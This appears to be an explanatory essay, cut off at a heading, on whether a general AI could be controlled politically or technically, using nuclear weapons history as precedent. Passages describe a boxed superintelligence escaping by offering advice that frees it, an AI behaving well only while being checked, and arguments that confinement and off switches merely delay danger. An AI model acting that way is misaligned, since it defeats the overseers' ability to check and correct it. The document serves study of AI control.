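# Whether a general AI could be controlled by politics or by science, and what past technologies show

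## What it would mean to control a general AI

A general AI is an artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. A superintelligence is a general AI that clearly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued about whether humans could control such machines. Governments might do it with laws and treaties, or scientists with technical methods. Nobody has yet had to control a superintelligence, so much of the evidence comes from existing AI systems and from older technologies, especially nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

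Those systems are already strong. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI models now write most of the software at the leading AI developers, though four years earlier they could hardly program at all. He reports similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, law and several other fields, and he thinks that one of his company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, showed that the most advanced systems pose a real risk to cybersecurity.

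### Political control and scientific control

Political control means that governments use laws, treaties, inspections or export rules to limit who builds or uses a technology. Scientific control means using technical methods to make a system do what people intend and to stop it when it does not. In AI, this includes alignment, which means making a system's goals match what its developers or users intend, and oversight, in which people or trusted systems check what an AI does and correct it. If both kinds of control fail badly enough, the result is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

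Scientific and political control can each fail while the other holds. The atomic bomb that American physicists tested in 1945 worked as they had designed it. According to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), they had calculated beforehand a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Political control was less successful. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have handed nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

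At Chernobyl in 1986, by contrast, the Soviet state had undisputed authority over the power station, but its operators still lost control of the reactor. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, blames a dangerous design, poor training, reckless operation and an emergency response that made matters worse. Roughly 35 people died soon afterwards, and projections put later deaths from cancer at about 4,000.

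Controlling a general AI would require both politics and science. Someone who stole a copy of a perfectly aligned model could still use it for their own ends, and a worldwide licensing law would be little use if a licensed laboratory could not stop its own system.

### Four ways to fail

Control of a technology can break down through spread, racing, accident or hidden cheating.

Spread, or proliferation, means that new holders get the technology. How easily they get it depends largely on whether it needs an excludable input, something scarce that others can be denied. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium. Joy pointed out that ideas need no mining or refining and "can be freely copied". AI falls between the two. A trained model consists of a file of numbers, its model weights, which is as easy to copy as any other file, and anyone with a copy can run it. But training a model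 takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, known as training compute, and therefore many specialized chips, which governments can at least try to withhold.

In a race, each party that has or wants a general AI hurries because it fears a rival will get ahead. None feels able to slow down alone, though all of them might prefer to go slower.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. The system may break down, as the reactor did, or it may do exactly what its makers told it to do, with results they did not foresee.

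Hidden cheating means secretly breaking a limit one claims to keep. The defense is verification, which means checking by inspection or remote observation that the parties to an agreement keep it. Joy thought verification is harder when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. Atomic tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but dangerous research in a commercial field looks much like the other work in that field. A party that cheats for long enough may be ready for breakout, which means leaving or breaking the agreement and building the forbidden thing before others can react. An AI might also cheat by behaving well only while people are checking.

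These failures feed one another. Suspicion of cheating can start a race, and people in a race take less care over accidents.

### Delay, partial limits and permanent prevention

Control comes in degrees. A measure may delay a technology by some years, limit who can use it, for what purposes and under what conditions, or prevent it permanently. Permanent prevention is far harder than delay or partial limits, because a single exception anywhere, at any time, undoes it. A treaty that did not last forever may still have succeeded in delaying a technology, even though it failed to prevent it permanently.

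Most proposals for controlling AI set partial limits of varying strength. Amodei describes a progression that begins with transparency rules, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Next come rules like those for aircraft, which would require outside testing and let the government block a model's release. If AI systems come to threaten humanity as a whole, he would consider still stricter rules, and he compares such systems to nuclear materials usable in weapons.

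The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who also offers mathematical arguments that control is impossible, doubts that such half measures count for much. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. He studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control it could also control any easier case, and because he expects humanity to get only one attempt. He also reports wide agreement that restricting what a superintelligence can do, by confining it or fitting an off switch, would at best delay the danger, and that a lasting solution would therefore have to shape its goals.

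That reasoning is persuasive about a superintelligence that already exists and has its own goals, but weaker about the years before one exists. A limit that delays the first such machine by twenty years does not make it safe, but people may know more about alignment when it arrives if they use the time to study it.

### Machines too fast to correct

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener explained how accidents could happen without superintelligence. He was arguing against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put into it, and that it must therefore always stay open to their correction. His counterexample was a checkers program that used its record of past games to work out which weighting of factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, correlated best with winning. It then played with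 the new weights, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener granted that people could probably understand any machine's behavior eventually, but they might understand it too late to act. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he brakes, even if his brakes are good. Wiener explained that control is a form of feedback, which requires information as well as the power to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a very fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to press it.

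Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner could go bankrupt from making unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The machine could cause this harm without being hostile or especially clever. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Researchers now call the problem of ensuring this the alignment problem.

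Wiener also drew a reason for worry from slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but in his view "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The analogy is limited because a human slave had purposes of his own before anyone enslaved him, while a machine's designers have at least some say in what it aims at. The bottle factory is a stronger example because it ruins its owner without any disobedience.

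### Machines that design machines

Wiener expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of thinking for a long time. The statistician I. J. Good asked what would happen once it no longer was. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Chalmers treats this as the basic argument on the subject in *The Singularity*.

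Good begins his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular, because people could trust the machine's instructions for controlling it only if it were already under control. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) put the burden on the designers instead. He wrote that the explosion might end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

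If Good is right, people must have control in place before the intelligence explosion starts. The speed of the explosion does not follow from his definitions, however. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, even a very capable machine might advance slowly enough for its makers to notice and correct a mistake.

### A ban, a prison and a set of rules

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, considered political and scientific control and rejected both. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that progress toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He wrote that advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

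This is the starkest version of the race argument. Vinge assumes that any ban will leave out someone able to build a general AI, or fail to detect cheating by someone it covers. That assumption would no longer hold if a treaty bound every capable state, building the AI required a scarce input that could be monitored, and inspections worked. The history of earlier weapons bears directly on whether states can reach and keep such a treaty.

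Vinge then turned to confinement. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could hold superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner, shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner pass in about five minutes for the masters. Vinge supposed that within some years of its own time the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

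This escape hardly depends on how secure the house is. The jailers built the machine for its advice, so they have to let some of that advice out and act on it. The machine composes advice far faster than they can check it, and they may not see which detail of a useful plan serves the machine's own ends. This is the same mismatch of speeds that Wiener described, but here the machine also has a motive to exploit it.

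Vinge assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, but a successfully aligned AI would not. He also leaves out some of the jailers' options. They could run the machine more slowly, pause it between questions, or accept only answers they can check themselves, such as mathematical proofs. Vinge himself called fast thinking the "weak" kind of superhuman intelligence, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He thought the strong kind, a mind better in quality, would be profoundly different, so it is harder to say how any jailer could control it.

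Precautions like these make a machine slower or more restricted, and therefore less useful. Vinge similarly argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would favor the dangerous version. On this account, engineers might well find a safe design, but competition would drive it off the market, and scientific control would have failed for a political reason.

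### Giving up the research

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared many of Vinge's fears and thought people could still choose to stop. In 2000 he proposed "relinquishment", which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He meant robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thought all three might produce things that copy themselves, and that small groups could one day work on them without large facilities or rare materials. He judged that technical shields against them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

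Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon the development of biological weapons, which the United States made alone and without preconditions. In his account, the weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but other states or terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer not developing them. Vinge's leader gains by pressing on, but the leader in Joy's example gains by abstaining because it expects its enemies to copy its work. Which case describes general AI depends on how quickly others could copy the leading model and how much the leader could do with it before they did.

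Joy conceded that the nuclear problem had been simpler in 1945, because governments could then separate military from commercial work fairly well, while the technologies that troubled him were mainly commercial. He thought verifying relinquishment would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and scientists willing to report their own colleagues. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) held that these technologies would inevitably be developed, and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight to relinquishment.

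### Collingridge's dilemma

Joy wanted limits before the harm had happened, when they are hardest to justify. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained that society can easily change a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then companies, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology and will defend it.

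Parson argues that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, in which every technology is uncontrollable. Industrial countries did clean up their cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, and civil aviation became extremely safe. Such control tends to succeed where people already understand how the harm comes about, as with exhaust fumes, or where a few competent organizations run the dangerous facilities. It works least well for what Parson calls "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". A machine that can do most intellectual work comes close to that by definition, although for now only a few companies train the most capable models. Parson adds that late control counts as success only where natural systems can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described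 would not allow for such a delay.

The first half of Collingridge's dilemma fits AI less well than the second. Wiener and Good described the danger in general terms more than sixty years ago, but lawmakers did not know what particular form it would take. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected any detailed law to miss the most important risks, so it supported transparency rules, which would keep options open until there was more evidence. Anthropic has a stake in the matter because such laws bind it. Still, Collingridge himself recommended keeping options open, and Genus and Stirling think that the many scholars who cite his dilemma undervalue this advice. Collingridge also recommended technologies that tolerate error, and systems made of many small units, which people can change more easily than a few very large ones. By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for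 binding rules, and he worried that governments' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

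## The atomic bomb and the failed plan for international control, 1939–1950

Physicists were the first to try to control the atomic bomb, and they began before anyone knew whether such a bomb was possible. In December 1938 two German chemists discovered that a neutron, an uncharged particle from the nucleus of an atom, could split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists called fission. If each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might release an enormous amount of energy. Nobody had yet measured whether fission released enough neutrons for this. The physicists were at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is easy to control but the case for controlling it is weak.

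### The physicists' pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs Szilard's attempts at control from letters and interviews. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

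Szilard revived the scheme in New York in January 1939, when he heard about fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris and the one at Columbia were the only two testing whether fission releases neutrons. He warned that fission might make bombs possible and promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

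That same week German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority view among his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back Columbia's papers. Within days Szilard's friends put together a pact. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of submission secured their credit, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined despite doubting that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

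Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's discovery of neutrons. He was mistaken, because those neutrons were a side effect too weak to sustain a chain reaction. His team later remembered other motives. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he could tell, only two refugees were promoting. He also worried that his team might lose funding for its work on nuclear power if others published first. On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, and official research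 programs followed.

The pact failed because a laboratory that expects its rivals to publish loses by staying silent, which is much the same reason Vinge later gave for expecting bans on AI to fail. But a second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, succeeded. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as the moderator in a reactor, the material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide the result, but he kept it quiet after a senior colleague made the same request. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon, and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

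In June 1940 two physicists in California published a paper describing the first step toward making plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, then persuaded American journals to send every paper on fission to a committee before printing it. Within weeks, and without the government's involvement, he had stopped sensitive work from appearing. Secrecy was far easier to achieve than it had been a year earlier, because France was collapsing, scientists in the warring countries had already stopped publishing, and a few editors could control most of what American physicists printed.

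The silence hid results, but it also revealed that there was something to hide. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it now appeared once a month instead of twice. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had vanished. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one, according to the science news site Scientific Russia. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet intelligence also confirmed the Western work.

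### Warnings to presidents and prime ministers

By 1944 governments were making the decisions. The United States was building a bomb in the Manhattan Project, with Britain as its junior partner, and both were hiding the work from their Soviet ally. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before the weapon existed. He put this to Winston Churchill in May and to Franklin Roosevelt in August (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). In a memorandum he called for a full exchange of information and a guarantee of common security, but he left open how to verify an agreement or dispose of existing weapons. Roosevelt, who habitually avoided disagreeing with people to their faces, let Bohr leave believing he had made an impression, but came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near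 the edge of mortal crimes".

In the Franck Report of June 1945, James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned that the United States could not keep its advantage for more than a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island first. But a panel of four physicists, including Fermi, advised the government that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition went through army channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard had himself helped to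 start the project by writing the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to begin building a bomb.

The scientists made good forecasts but had little influence. Secrecy stopped them from appealing to voters or to Congress, the most senior among them disagreed about using the bomb, and the president's few close advisers were trying to finish a war. The bombing of Hiroshima removed the barrier of secrecy, and physicists became celebrities, formed lobby groups and argued in public for international control. By March 1946 the American government had a detailed plan for it, drafted largely by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb.

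### Owning the mines

Stalin had agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the board's scheme. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that oversaw the board.

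*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* began by rejecting a treaty that would ban bombs and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. A reactor that generates electricity can also produce plutonium, so if countries could run reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each owner meant to do with lawful material. The report concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security against the diversion of this material to weapons, and that a ban which left reactors in national hands would encourage secret evasion.

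*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than individual countries, carry out the dangerous steps. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy. It would mine and refine the ore, and run the large reactors and the plants that separate out the explosive form of uranium. Countries could still do research, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually run their own power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority. Inspectors would not have to guess at a country's motives, because any uranium mine it opened would break the rules. The report called it "far easier to discover an operation that should not be going on" than to tell whether a lawful one is being misused. The consultants thought that a secret program running from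 mine to bomb would be too large to hide.

The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that it would be the first to learn if a new process became dangerous. Its engineers would visit national power stations to give technical advice, and would see more as helpful colleagues than inspectors could as policemen. A government could still break out by seizing the plants on its own soil. The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries, so that a seizure would warn everyone else and leave them with plants of their own.

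The scheme relied partly on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The consultants believed that the Authority could mix in another form of the same element, which would make the fuel useless for bombs but still good for power. They admitted that a country with enough skill and effort could undo this, and other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that it was misguided, and that this was perhaps foreseeable. Without denaturing, national power stations would have been much more dangerous than the consultants supposed, and the Authority would have had to own more of the industry or inspect it more closely.

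*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also left the most contentious questions to diplomats. It said that control of raw materials had to come first, but that governments could negotiate when the United States would hand over its plants and knowledge. It did not say what should happen to existing American bombs or how to punish a violator. It assured American readers that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan collapsed. The Soviet government had good reason to find this alarming.

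### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He returned most of the mining and refining to private companies, which weakened the plan's central idea that any national or private mine would itself be a warning. He also filled the gaps the consultants had left on enforcement. *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, recounts that he set specific penalties for offenses such as illegally owning atomic bombs, and insisted that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape them. The penalties might include atomic attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the United States would eliminate its own stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state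 could build a bomb.

Under the plan Baruch presented on June 14, 1946, the Soviet Union would submit to controls before the United States disarmed. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months, so the United States would have to disarm before any reliable controls existed. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, one committee would organize the exchange of scientific information, and another would monitor compliance. The Security Council veto would stay.

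Much of the public argument was about the veto, probably the least important issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that no vote could force a great power to obey. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and other countries could go to war whether or not it used its veto. But Baruch had told Americans that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

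Soviet diplomats adjusted their position that autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned Moscow in October that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but these would sit within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The documents show that he followed the talks closely, but not that he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

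On December 31 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan next had to go through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it went no further. Delegates kept up a token debate into 1948.

### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation for the plan's failure is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He launched a crash program in August 1945, immediately after Hiroshima. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. If Gromyko was right, no American draft could have succeeded. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so Stalin's resolve may have depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

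That expectation was reasonable. The United States was sending its soldiers home and feared the Soviet army in Europe. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of the bomb, the country would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Baruch's team thought its plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and was content with no deal because it expected the country to lead in atomic weapons for decades. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, told Congress that the only choices were an enforceable agreement to outlaw the weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for America and its dependable allies.

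Even two governments that sincerely wanted an agreement would have struggled over the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at the start. The United States could then still abandon the agreement and keep its bombs. If the Americans had moved first, they would have risked giving up their bombs only for the Soviet Union to refuse the survey.

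Inspection also had a drawback for the Soviet Union, because whoever knew where its atomic plants were could bomb them. Several American generals favored attacking before the Soviets had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. The United States did not attack in part because its planners did not know where to aim and had very few bombs, about seven at the end of 1946. Any inspection thorough enough to convince Washington that there was no secret program would also have revealed the targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have satisfied the Americans without looking to the Soviet leadership like a threat to its existence.

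Secrecy and spying made agreement harder. In February 1946 the press revealed that Soviet spies had been after atomic information, and American support for sharing anything fell sharply. Most of the public believed the country could guard a single "atomic secret", and scientists failed to persuade them that the basic physics was already in print and that the hard part was industrial. The spies did help the Soviet program. According to a Wilson Center study, the program's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, drew up requests for technical information and judged what came back from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. The Soviet program also benefited from the official account of the project that the American government published in August 1945, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Spying therefore explains how quickly the bomb spread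 better than it explains why the talks failed, since both governments had stronger reasons to distrust each other.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Success would have required a radically different situation, such as equal military strength on both sides or a more accommodating Soviet leader. Still, they are struck that a government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon seriously discussed giving it away, and that even hard-headed officials supported this for a time. But that support was shallow, and most of it disappeared within months as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

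They acknowledge that their study covers a single case, which one large shock might have turned out differently, so they advise readers to learn more from how the decisions were made than from the outcome. They also acknowledge that their evidence is mostly American, because historians have had much less Soviet material. This especially weakens their claim that the failure was overdetermined, since much of it rests on what Stalin would have accepted. The best-supported part of their account is the problem of inspection and sequence, which does not depend on knowing what Stalin thought. Both governments were racing, and neither could rule out hidden cheating by the other except on terms that one of them thought too dangerous. Fear of accidents played little part.

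### How long the monopoly lasted

American officials might have tried harder if they had known how little time they had. Their estimates of how long other countries would need varied widely:

| Who | When | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior science officials | September 1944 | Others could catch up within four years |
| General Groves | From November 1945 | Usually 20 years |
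| Acheson–Lilienthal consultants | March 1946 | Profound change within five to 20 years |
| Military planners (the "Pincher" war plan) | 1946 | Monopoly probably lasts until 1956 |
| About 60 percent of Americans in a survey | October 1947 | The Soviet Union is already making bombs in quantity |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The test surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

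Groves based his forecast on the belief that the United States could keep uranium from other countries. He was secretly buying up the world's supply, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of world output. He thought the Soviet Union had only poor ore and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly, but he underestimated both its access to good ore and its industrial capacity. Because he treated the buying program as a state secret, few people could question the reasoning behind his forecast. Bush, Conant and Szilard all disagreed, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules stifled their objections. Groves's confidence encouraged complacency among officials. Those who expected decades of monopoly saw little need for concessions, and many even opposed a program to detect Soviet tests. Control of uranium may well have slowed the Soviet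 program, but the American monopoly did not last the two decades Groves had expected.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test raised the question of whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and it can be hundreds or even thousands of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the country should rush to develop one. All eight who attended advised against it. Six of them, including Conant and Oppenheimer, thought nobody should ever build it, because its power to kill civilians had no natural limit. They also thought the United States could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb with the atomic bombs it already had.

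The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that the pledge could work even without inspectors, since other countries would probably detect the test that any serious program required. The Soviet Union would not have had to open its territory to foreigners, the obstacle that had defeated Baruch. The United States would also have given up less than under Baruch's plan, because it did not yet have the weapon. However, the pledge would not have stopped secret research, so a country could have prepared a design in private and then abandoned the pledge by testing it.

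Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller and the military chiefs, argued that the Soviet Union would build one whatever the United States did. When three senior officials brought Truman their recommendation, he asked whether the Russians could make such a bomb. They said yes, and the meeting ended within minutes. On January 31, 1950, he announced that work on the bomb would go ahead, without having asked the Soviet government whether it would accept a mutual ban.

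Such an offer might well have failed. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But Sakharov was describing a one-sided halt, while Fermi and Rabi had proposed a pledge that bound both sides and that each could check from a distance. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device in 1953 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from more than 100 warheads in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

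## Nuclear weapons since 1950

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and most experts expected many more countries to follow. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later only nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built a few bombs but gave them up. Political control therefore limited the spread of the bomb much better than Kennedy feared. It did less to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from racing to build more weapons, and historians still argue over how close the world came to an accidental war.

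### Why so few countries built the bomb

Kennedy based his warning on a secret study from his defense secretary. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear specialist at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, describes it in the magazine Asterisk. The study named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The list was reasonable, since China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built the bomb, but it was a mistake to expect many more countries to follow as the bomb got cheaper. Forecasters mostly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. About two dozen countries still keep some of the necessary capability in reserve, but Robichaud thinks the great majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages of having the weapon and decided against it.

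The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to encourage that decision through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 may keep theirs for now, but they promise not to help anyone else get one and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament.

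The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less than the Baruch Plan, because it left reactors and fuel plants under national control. It was also weak at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The CIA then judged that ten other countries had the potential and the incentive to follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. India's test alarmed the exporting countries, which agreed to sell nuclear goods on a "trigger list" only under IAEA inspection and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set rules for sensitive exports. These controls worked because exporters could restrict other countries' access to highly enriched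 uranium and plutonium. Making either took large plants with specialized parts that few companies sold.

While export controls made the bomb harder to build, alliances gave countries less reason to want it. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and could threaten to withdraw its protection from those that pursued them. South Korea gave up a secret weapons program in the 1970s under such pressure. The Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions among its allies. Alliances cannot explain every case. Sweden, which was neutral, also dropped an advanced program. Robichaud thinks the growing belief that countries should not acquire nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats, though its influence is harder to measure.

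### How inspectors count nuclear material

Much of the IAEA's inspection work is bookkeeping. Each government has to keep accounts of its nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. For each area of a plant they do a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

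Inspectors weigh and sample a random selection of containers, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can secretly move material between visits.

The result is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a gap matters. They use the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for one bomb. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) quotes a definition that sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, in material enriched to at least 20 percent.

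The method works well at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, but less well at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen any. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had feared that inspectors would face such difficulties.

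In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Robichaud points out that the agency can do this because governments understand which nuclear activities are dangerous and how to monitor them. When he wrote, there was no similar consensus about AI.

### Cheating and breakout

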